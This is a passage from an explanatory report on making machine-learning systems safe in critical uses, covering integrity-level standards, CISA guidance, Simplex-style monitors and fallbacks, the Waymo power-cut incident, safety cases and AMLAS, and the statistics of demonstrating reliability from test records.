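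ISO/IEC give two examples of machine learning inside a safety function, a camera system that detects pedestrians for a car and a warehouse robot's protective stop. They put both at level A1 and in Class II because they judge that suitable methods exist for each property the model needs. For the robot, these methods include test plans, statistical analysis and independent review, but the example doesn't specify how many images a tester needs or how many missed people would be too many. Listing a method for every problem is easier than showing that the methods together make the robot safe enough, and an assessor who wants that shown could reasonably put the same robot in Class III.

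### Successors

ISO/IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. Unlike a technical report, a specification can contain requirements that a public body could write into a contract. Part 3 of *Artificial intelligence* will contain examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page. Drafts at this stage can still change a great deal, so it would be unwise to write Part 3 into a contract based on that draft.

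Car makers already have their own specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and on ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. AI needs both because it can fail without malfunctioning in the usual sense, as when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the selection of training data, testing and monitoring in use, and calls for a structured argument that the AI is safe. A transport authority buying self-driving buses could refer to it, but a waterworks could only borrow ideas from it because it is written for road vehicles.

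### Whether integrity levels can be adapted

Morikawa and Matsubara believe that machine learning development cannot directly meet functional safety standards. A conventional program does what its developers designed it to do, so evidence that they worked carefully helps predict how it will behave. But a trained model generalises from a limited set of examples and can give a wrong answer even if its developers followed every step correctly. If this is right, applying SIL 2 methods to a neural network gives little reason to expect a SIL 2 failure rate. Salay and colleagues add that better training data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough for high integrity levels.

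One reply is to rewrite the methods in terms of their purpose. Salay and colleagues suggest that a standard could replace a rule about variable names with a requirement to use accepted techniques for making software clearer. This would remove the bias towards conventional programming languages, but someone would still have to find techniques that make a neural network clear enough to review.

Another reply is to measure the failure rate directly. IEC 61508 lists probabilistic testing among its techniques. If a model handles 149 independent, representative demands without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 2% of such demands. Lowering that limit to 0.2% takes about 1,500 demands without a failure. A waterworks could run that many simulated overdoses in an afternoon.

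ISO/IEC accept that a tester can put a confidence interval on a model's error rate, but only if the test data is representative, meaning that it sufficiently resembles the data the model will receive in use. This assumption is the weak point, because a drought or an attacker can break it. After retraining, the count of test results also restarts from zero. Becker and colleagues call the proposed use of probabilistic criteria for AI "as promising as it is controversial".

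Morikawa and Matsubara also propose combining three or more different models, so that one can fail without causing harm. If each of three models failed on 1% of demands, independently of the others, all three would fail together on one demand in a million. But if a tenth of each model's failures came from cases that all three get wrong, such as water unlike any in the training data, they would fail together on at least one demand in a thousand, which is too often for SIL 3.

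Their most conventional proposal is to put an independent monitor beside the model and assign the SIL to the monitor. At the waterworks, the trip would have to meet SIL 2 and the dosing model would have no level. Engineers know how to do this, but it applies integrity levels to the monitor rather than adapting them to machine learning. Some safety engineers would rather replace the levels with a structured argument for each system.

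Even then, the waterworks could not ignore the model's error rate, because the 0.2% limit for the trip is strict enough only if the model causes no more than 0.5 demands a year. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the engineers would need about six years of representative operation without a dangerous target. They could save time by replaying old readings through the model, if those readings included the kinds of water on which it is more likely to make errors.

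## Keeping AI out of safety functions

The waterworks in the chlorine example relies on a simple trip to prevent an overdose, so it can use a dosing model without trusting it completely. Joint guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies, issued in December 2025, applies the same idea to operational technology in general. Operators may use AI in a plant but should be able to run the plant safely without it.

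### The joint guidance

CISA sets out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks, how developers secure it and what staff need to learn about it.
2. Decide whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job with less risk.
3. Set up governance that makes clear who is responsible for what, and test the AI away from the live plant first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that critical operations continue if the AI fails.

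The guidance illustrates the second principle with an invented example of an operator considering AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets targets beforehand, such as 25% less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare. The example lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk of a missed failure, which would usually be worse.

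The guidance also lists ten risks of using AI in a plant. The table applies them to the waterworks.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An attacker alters the dosing model |
| Data quality | A badly calibrated sensor supplied the training data |
| Drift | The works changes its treatment process, and the model's doses become less accurate |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot tell why the model raised the dose |
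| Operator overload | False alarms distract the operator from a real fault |
| Regulatory compliance | The works cannot show an inspector how the model chose a dose |
| Dependency | Operators forget how to set the dose by hand |
| Interoperability | The model and an old controller use different data formats |
| Complexity | A fault takes longer to find because the system has more parts |
| Reliability | A language model invents a sensor reading |

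CISA states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. The first reason could equally apply to the dosing model, while the second applies mainly to language models. The phrase "AI such as" leaves it unclear whether the advice covers both kinds of model. CISA cannot mean to ban all AI that affects safety, because its guidance mentions small predictive models in local controllers that help to maintain a known safe state.

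The advice on fallback is clearer. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a safety limit. Their existing safety procedures should also cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it. Since some suppliers now build AI into ordinary plant equipment, CISA wants contracts to let operators decide when to turn those features off.

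The guidance also suggests that safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. This conflicts with keeping AI out of safety functions if the anomaly detector is itself a trained model, because the waterworks would again depend on machine learning to stop an overdose. Such a detector is a sensible extra alarm, but it should not replace the fixed limit.

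### The argument for exclusion

CISA argues only briefly for keeping language models out of safety decisions. A fuller argument is that equipment performing a safety function must have demonstrated reliability. Nobody can yet demonstrate this for language models or large neural networks, partly because nobody can show that the test data resembles every input the model will receive. Operators should therefore use a simpler device that can do the same job and whose reliability engineers know how to demonstrate.

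This holds AI to the same standard as people, despite the objection that it sets a higher one. When operators set the dose by hand, the works had an automatic trip so that it did not rely on them as the last protection.

Another objection is that a model might prevent accidents that a simple device would miss. A model that has learned the early signs of an overdose could raise the alarm before chlorine reaches its limit. The works can still have this benefit if the model only warns the operator and the trip acts independently of it. Keeping the model out of the safety function has little downside here, but only because a simple device exists.

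Whether a safety function can work without AI depends on the problem it has to solve. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum) distinguishes the complexity of a program from the complexity of the problem it solves, which is what remains in the simplest version that is still complete and accurate. A programmer can simplify a badly written program but not the problem. A device that stops a chlorine overdose only has to compare a number with a limit, but one that recognises pedestrians has to cope with raincoats, wheelchairs, darkness and people half hidden behind vans.

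### Recognising a pedestrian

Part of the pedestrian problem is simpler than it looks. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, consider machine learning "inherently unverifiable", but they describe a conventional program that uses LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, to detect obstacles. Under stated conditions, the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

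y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

Suppose that b is 0.2 metres and k is 0.01. The program is then certain to detect a person 1.2 metres tall at up to 100 metres, but it is certain to detect someone lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at about 30 kilometres an hour or less. The speed at which the car can rely on the guarantee therefore depends on the height of the obstacle, and a transport authority would have to decide which obstacles the guarantee must cover.

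The program also cannot tell what an obstacle is, so it would stop for an empty cardboard box as it would for a child. In the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, a full stop is the only action it can take. The program cannot predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. An authority that buys self-driving buses can therefore use a simple device to avoid hitting large objects ahead, but it needs machine learning for the rest, and other evidence that the machine learning is safe enough.

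Excluding AI completely also makes the simple device clumsier than necessary. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety program sends the machine-learning software the limit that a plan breaks and requests a new plan. It stops the car only if the new plan is also unsafe. The program can also use lane markings detected by machine learning to account for which lane an obstacle is in. Safety standards prohibit a safety program from relying on such information, but the team derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. These conditions concern how faults spread between parts of the software, and a buyer would have to check that the software in the actual vehicle meets them.

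### Monitors and fallback controllers

For plants and vehicles where a simple check does exist, engineers can let AI do the everyday work and keep the check separate. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, described an architecture of this kind, known as Simplex. In the words of Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, it "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second" of two control programs. A Simplex system repeats the following steps many times:

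1. The AI controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state of the plant after that action.
3. If the predicted state is safe, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor substitutes the action of a conventional controller.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes this rule as

u_act = u_des if the predicted state lies in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

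Here u_des is the proposed action, u_b is the backup action, u_act is the action that reaches the plant, and C_S is the set of safe states. Runtime assurance is the general name for methods that check a controller's actions while it runs.

The safe set has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but which no driver could stop in time. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the conventional controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The monitor has to switch to the conventional controller before the plant leaves the recovery region.

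The monitor can be much simpler than the AI because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A short program can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order and has no missing entries, however complicated the program that sorted it. If the list is wrong, a backup can sort it again using a slow method that has been proved correct. The backup can be slow because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it does not have to do everything the AI does.

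This differs from the proposal to run several different models together, where safety depends on the models not sharing a weakness. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises Sha's view that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

With Simplex, engineers also don't have to validate a model again after retraining, because the safety argument concerns the monitor and the backup and holds whatever the AI proposes. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. Engineers also have to design the switching rule for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

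A version of this design has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a human pilot, but the monitor would work the same way with an AI. This case suits the design unusually well because the position of the ground is known and pulling up is nearly always the right way to avoid it.

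### A margin for chlorine

Suppose chlorine in the water leaving the works must stay below 4 milligrams per litre, and the dosing model's target is normally between 1.5 and 2. The monitor can make two checks.

The monitor checks the model's proposed dose by dividing the amount of chlorine by the flow of water. If the model proposes 1,000 grams an hour for a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the result is 2 milligrams per litre, which is acceptable. At the same flow, 2,500 grams an hour would give 5 milligrams per litre, so the monitor would reject it.

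For the water itself, the monitor compares the sensor's reading with a switching point. This point has to be well below 4, because chlorine can go on rising before anything takes effect. Suppose that:

- the sensor reports the concentration as it was three minutes ago (d = 3);
- the monitor checks the reading once a minute (c = 1);
- the conventional controller takes a minute to have an effect (a = 1);
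- the concentration rises by at most 0.2 milligrams per litre a minute with the pump running flat out (r = 0.2);
- the sensor may read up to 0.1 too low (e = 0.1).

The switching point is then

4 − r(d + c + a) − e = 4 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.9.

The calculation uses the pump's maximum rate, so it holds even if the model sets the chlorine flow as high as the pump can deliver.

If the sensor's delay were eight minutes instead of three, the switching point would drop to 1.9, and the conventional controller would take over on ordinary days. Engineers could move the sensor closer to the dosing point or fit a smaller pump. Halving the maximum rate would bring the switching point back to 2.9.

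The fallback should also keep dosing chlorine, since water without it may carry germs. When the conventional controller takes over, it should add chlorine in proportion to the flow, at a fixed 1.5 milligrams per litre. Unlike the model's dose, this one does not adjust for temperature and water quality, but it keeps the water disinfected. The trip that shuts the chlorine valve stays in place in case the fallback fails as well.

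### Faulty sensors and hazards without a limit

A monitor that shares the dosing model's chlorine sensor can miss an overdose for the same reason as the alarm in the earlier example. A second sensor helps, unless both draw from the same clogged pipe. Checking the proposed dose against the water flow doesn't require a chlorine sensor, so it would still catch a grossly excessive dose. Bansal and colleagues likewise prefer using different methods or kinds of sensor to duplicating the same one.

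The guarantee also depends on the engineers' description of the plant. If a contractor replaced the pump with one twice as powerful and nobody updated the monitor, chlorine could rise by 0.4 a minute. In the worst case, it would reach 5 before the fallback took effect, even though the monitor worked as designed.

Some hazards cannot be defined as a limit on a sensor reading. In the ambulance control room, software can apply a rule that any patient who is not breathing goes to the top of the queue. That rule does not help a man whose wife says only that he has "gone a funny colour". A monitor that could interpret her words would need a language model, and the control room would have to trust that model instead. The benefits office can use simple software to block any letter that contains an address marked as secret, but not to detect a misleading summary of a case.

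### When stopping is dangerous

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that stopping is not always a safe fallback for vehicles, though designers often treat it as one. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, programs its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until they get an answer. The employee advises the car but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

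Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state's public utilities commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, answers slowed down and some cars waited at junctions. At 5:46, the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later.

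The filing records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, over 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

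Waiting for advice is a reasonable fallback for one car, but the power cut made hundreds of cars ask at about the same time. If each of the 829 cars normally asked for help once every two hours and each answer took 30 seconds, three or four employees would be busy at any moment. If each car asked every ten minutes instead, the company would need about 41 employees, and with fewer the queue would keep growing. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car, so the real figures are not public.

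Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would shorten the queue but might not clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

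Waymo now gets an alert when requests suddenly increase. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can also tell its cars about a regional power cut, so that they don't need to ask for help at dark lights. This should prevent the same queue, but it removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without it, but Waymo does not say how many of those crossings a person confirmed.

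Operators can also stop the service before cars get stuck. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet and paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. One car still blocked a flooded junction. Regulators can go further and keep a system out of places it handles badly. The day before the flood, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported a state order that followed encounters with construction zones on a freeway. CPUC (2026), the utilities commission, had earlier asked Waymo for more detail on how it protects riders during disruptions.

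### Human takeover

The same queue can form at a waterworks if forty pumping stations hand control to two operators during one storm. Even with one operator for each station, people may respond too slowly. In the chlorine calculation, the conventional controller took one minute to have an effect. If an operator needed ten minutes to notice the alarm, work out what was wrong and change the dose, the switching point would fall from 2.9 to 1.1. That is below the normal dose, so the works would hand over control all the time.

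CISA recommends limiting how much AI actively controls a plant without a person in the loop, but also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The two points are compatible if the conventional controller takes over automatically and the operator then investigates. Even an attentive person can't intervene without the time and means to act. The F-16 student's instructor was watching the dive from another aircraft and called three times for him to recover, but the student was unconscious and the instructor could not control the student's aircraft.

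Most operators will not watch closely, partly because of false alarms. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. An alarm that checks the plant every hour and wrongly goes off once in 1,000 checks would produce nearly nine false alarms a year. If dangerous doses occur once in two years, an operator will deal with about 17 false alarms for every real one, and may well assume that the next one is false.

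Heavy reliance on AI may also erode the manual skills that operators need when it fails, according to CISA, although its guidance gives no measurements of how quickly this happens. The loss would matter most when water quality is unusual, because the model is likely to fail then and choosing a dose by hand is hardest.

CISA recommends written procedures and training that lets staff check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. A waterworks could also turn off the dosing model for one day a month. Operators would practise setting the dose by hand for part of the day and run the conventional controller for the rest, which would test whether the fallback still works.

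## Safety cases and the evidence they need

A waterworks that has fitted a monitor, a fallback controller and a trip around its dosing model must still convince its managers and regulator that the whole arrangement is safe enough. Engineers in many hazardous industries do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), follows the usual definition: a safety case sets out organised reasoning, backed by evidence, to show that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965. Carmakers, health services and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

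### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes into a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as a test result or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

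A safety case can easily omit the argument connecting its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Test results can show that the testers did not elicit such an attack from the system, but someone still has to argue that more skilled or more patient people would also fail.

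Writing the argument down also exposes assumptions that a standard leaves unstated. According to Adler and Klaes (2022) in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, an auditor can check every document that a functional safety standard requires, but the standard leaves implicit why those documents together show that a machine is safe. This matters when an old assumption fails, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple. Adler and Klaes therefore propose that engineers argue the case for each system individually instead of choosing methods from a table by safety integrity level.

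### A short case for the dosing model

The waterworks could start from the top claim that too much chlorine will poison customers no more than once in 10,000 years. The claim applies to this site and the present pump, while the dosing model sets the target. To keep the example short, it does not count any protection from the monitor or the fallback controller.

The argument is the earlier calculation for the trip. If the model, the alarm and the trip fail independently, the expected number of poisonings a year is

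0.5 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0001.

Each number needs its own claim and evidence, and so does the independence.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for a dangerous dose at most once in two years | Engineers replayed six years of old readings through it without a dangerous target | Those years included no severe drought |
| The alarm brings a colleague in nine times out of ten | Unannounced drills | Staff may be slower at night |
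| The trip fails on at most 0.2% of demands | Valve tests every five weeks, records of how the software was written | The valve may stick more often in cold weather |
| The failures are independent | Drawings that show separate sensors, pipes and power supplies | One contractor calibrates all the sensors |

The weakest step is the inference from the six years of readings to the claim about the model. The engineers can repeat the drills, test the valve again in January and hire a second contractor, but they cannot collect readings from a drought that has not happened. If the model asked for a dangerous dose once a month during a three-month drought, the expected number of poisonings in that year would be 3 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0006, six times the limit. Wrongly assuming that the protections are independent could do more damage, since a single cause that defeated all of them might poison people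 every two years, but engineers can look for such causes on the site today.

They can strengthen the weak step by claiming less. The works could let the model set the dose only while temperature, flow and murkiness stay within the range seen in those six years, and switch to the conventional controller otherwise. Adler and Klaes give a similar example of a system that detects workers with an infrared camera. The camera has to pick up body heat through clothing, so the site may have to restrict what workers wear.

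The supplier of the dosing model can make a narrower claim about how its product behaves when the sensors are accurate. The waterworks then has to show that its sensors are accurate enough for that claim to apply.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The waterworks can rely on its trip, but the ambulance-ranking model has no simple device behind it, so evidence about the model itself has to support more of the argument. AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for producing such evidence. Its six stages could go as follows for the ranking model:

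1. Scoping. Engineers work out how the model could contribute to harm and give it a safety requirement that does not mention machine learning. For example, a patient in cardiac arrest must go to the top of the queue at once.
2. Safety requirements. They turn this into something measurable. The model must put at least 99% of cardiac arrests in the top category, including when the line is bad or the caller speaks little English.
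3. Data management. They specify what data the model needs, collect it and divide it into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set.
4. Model learning. Developers train several candidate models, keep a log of their decisions and use the internal test set to choose one.
5. Verification. Other people test the chosen model on the verification set, which the developers have never seen. They may also prove some of its properties mathematically.
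6. Deployment. Engineers connect the model to the control room's software, try it on realistic scenarios and monitor it for errors and broken assumptions.

At the end of each stage, the team writes the corresponding part of the safety case. If the results are bad, they return to an earlier stage. For example, if the model misses cardiac arrests when there is shouting in the background, they may need more recordings with shouting, or a different requirement.

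Performance scores can leave out how dangerous an error is. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, though an accuracy score counts the two errors equally. In the control room, ranking a sprained ankle too high wastes a crew's time, while ranking a cardiac arrest too low can kill the patient. If a team penalised only rankings that were too low, the model would put every call at the top, so the team has to set limits for both kinds of error.

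AMLAS's criteria for the data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model from the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure, which hospitals would use for both men and women although 93.6% of its training data came from men. They also cite an eye-disease study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists adjudicated the correct diagnoses together instead of voting on them. An ambulance service would likewise have to decide whether to treat the crew's or the hospital's account of a call as correct.

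One of their examples for the deployment stage is too optimistic. In it, a pedestrian detector that cannot reach 80% accuracy on every camera frame compensates by taking the majority verdict from several frames. If the detector were right on 80% of frames and its errors were independent, the majority verdict from five frames would be right 94% of the time. But errors in different frames can have the same cause. If a child is half hidden behind a van in all five frames, the detector may miss the child in most of them.

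*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process yields 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. But AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as given, so a city would have to decide separately how many missed cardiac arrests to tolerate. It also focuses on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. A benefits office could not carry out the data and learning stages for a language model that its supplier trained on the public web.

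### How much a clean test record proves

The earlier figure of 1,500 clean demands for a 0.2% limit follows from a general rule. If a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, a clean record leaves roughly

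p < 3/n.

The same rule works for hours or miles. The table shows how much failure-free experience various targets need.

| Target | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 0.2% of demands | 1,500 demands |
| Fewer than one failure in ten million hours | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
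| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper compared self-driving cars with the US road death rate at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance, and longer if anybody died.

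The billion-hour target for catastrophic failures in airliners is less excessive than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also contains many critical systems, which is another reason for a strict target.

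Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what somebody with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. Their answer is that it will run for another t hours without failure with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer would first have to see a billion. More confidence than this is justified only if the observer already had good reason to trust the system.

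A supplier's reputation is limited evidence that its next system will be safe. If a development method has produced n adequate systems out of n, the same calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be adequate. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is low for a system that could kill people. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software systems.

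Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because the faults that show up often tend to be removed first. In one set of test data, nearly twelve times as much running time raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software works and correctly recognises failures. A waterworks can simulate a million days of dosing in a week, but checking the results requires knowing the right dose for each day. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends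 on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Unrepresentative tests and changed models

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble real use. If they leave out a share q of real cases, a clean record does not rule out failure on every one of those cases, and the upper limit becomes roughly

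3/n + q.

If the tests leave out 1% of cases, 1,500 clean trials give a limit of 1.2% instead of 0.2%. A million more trials of the same kind would not bring it below 1%. Identifying the calls that the tests leave out, such as those from people whispering because an attacker is in the house, may therefore improve safety more than repeating the existing tests.

A good test result in one place may not hold in another, so a rural ambulance service cannot simply adopt a test report from London. Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and they know of no way to calculate one site's figure from another's.

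Simulators are useful for cases too dangerous to stage, but they introduce their own errors. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) recommend moving gradually from simulation to the real world and correcting both the vehicle and the simulator along the way.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, like other retraining, makes earlier validation obsolete. A public body may not choose when its system changes, because suppliers of large language models can update them without notice, as Lee and colleagues note.

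A waterworks that retrained its model every month could replay the old readings through each new version. But if the developers adjust the model each month after seeing the results, they will gradually fit it to those six years of readings, and a clean replay will become weaker evidence of safety. Hawkins and colleagues keep the verification data away from developers for this reason. The waterworks would also need fresh readings for later versions, as part of keeping the safety case current.

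### Letting the field record decide

Some people think that a safety case demands the wrong kind of proof. An examiner watches a new human driver for less than an hour, nobody writes a structured argument that she is safe, and the public accepts that drivers as a group will injure people at a certain rate. These critics argue that if a machine does the same job and injures fewer people, keeping it off the road while engineers perfect the safety case leads to avoidable deaths.

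Littlewood and Strigini accept part of this. They mention telephone exchanges with complex software that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, based on long use of many copies. They also observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, because surgeons make mistakes too.

Waymo has the most relevant record for AI. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at the company examined 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, which they estimated from police reports and adjusted for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but this estimate is less certain because there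 were few such crashes (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

Waymo employees did the study, so it may be biased. Peer review reduces this worry, but reviewers do not collect the data again. The baseline is also open to dispute, because it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic brakes. Including them makes sense for a city that wants to know whether Waymo is safer than its present traffic, but not for one that could instead require sober professional drivers in new cars.

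The record provides little information about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average could easily have had none. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so the record covers a series of versions rather than the current one. Crash figures also leave out other harms, such as a Waymo car blocking a fire engine during the San Francisco power cut.

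Even with these objections, the study is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on those streets. It is less useful as an example for public services in general. Waymo could collect this record only by exposing the public to cars whose safety it had not yet demonstrated in this way, so somebody had to justify the first million miles by other means. Most services also have too few cases for such a study. Suppose that dispatchers underrate 5% of cardiac arrests and an AI model underrates 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a service would need about 6,700 cardiac arrests handled by dispatchers and another 6,700 handled by the model. A control room with 1,000 a year would need over 13 years to collect them.

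Hawkins and colleagues allow risk criteria to come from a comparison with the existing system, so a field record can serve as evidence within a safety case. The rest of the case then has to explain why next year's results will resemble those in the record.

### Practice in the health service

Ambulance services in England already work with safety cases. Two standards apply to health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018. The manufacturer has to run a risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer's work may include hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that risks are under control, and reviewing the safety case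 report and hazard log, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*

For the ranking model, the supplier's hazard log might include "critically ill patient waits because the model ranks the call too low". The controls might be a fixed rule that puts any patient who is not breathing at the top, and an instruction that dispatchers must be able to override the order. The ambulance service would then assess the risk in its own control room, where it might find problems that the supplier's tests could not reveal. If dispatchers are too busy to read past the third call on the screen, for example, they will not notice an urgent call ranked below it, and the service has to change the staffing or the display.

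The standards fit machine learning badly in other ways. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), an NHS pharmacist who specialises in electronic prescribing, objects that the standards assume software behaves consistently, testing reveals all the risks and deployment matches testing. NHS England concedes that the standards do not adequately deal with the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025, and every group named AI governance as one of the gaps. Yet all the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements and concluded that no other existing standard could replace these two. A public consultation on improving them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

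### Practice in nuclear power and aviation

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise operators to manage AI according to how serious its failure would be and how much it can do on its own. By this reasoning, a model that sorts maintenance records needs much less scrutiny than one that adjusts cooling.

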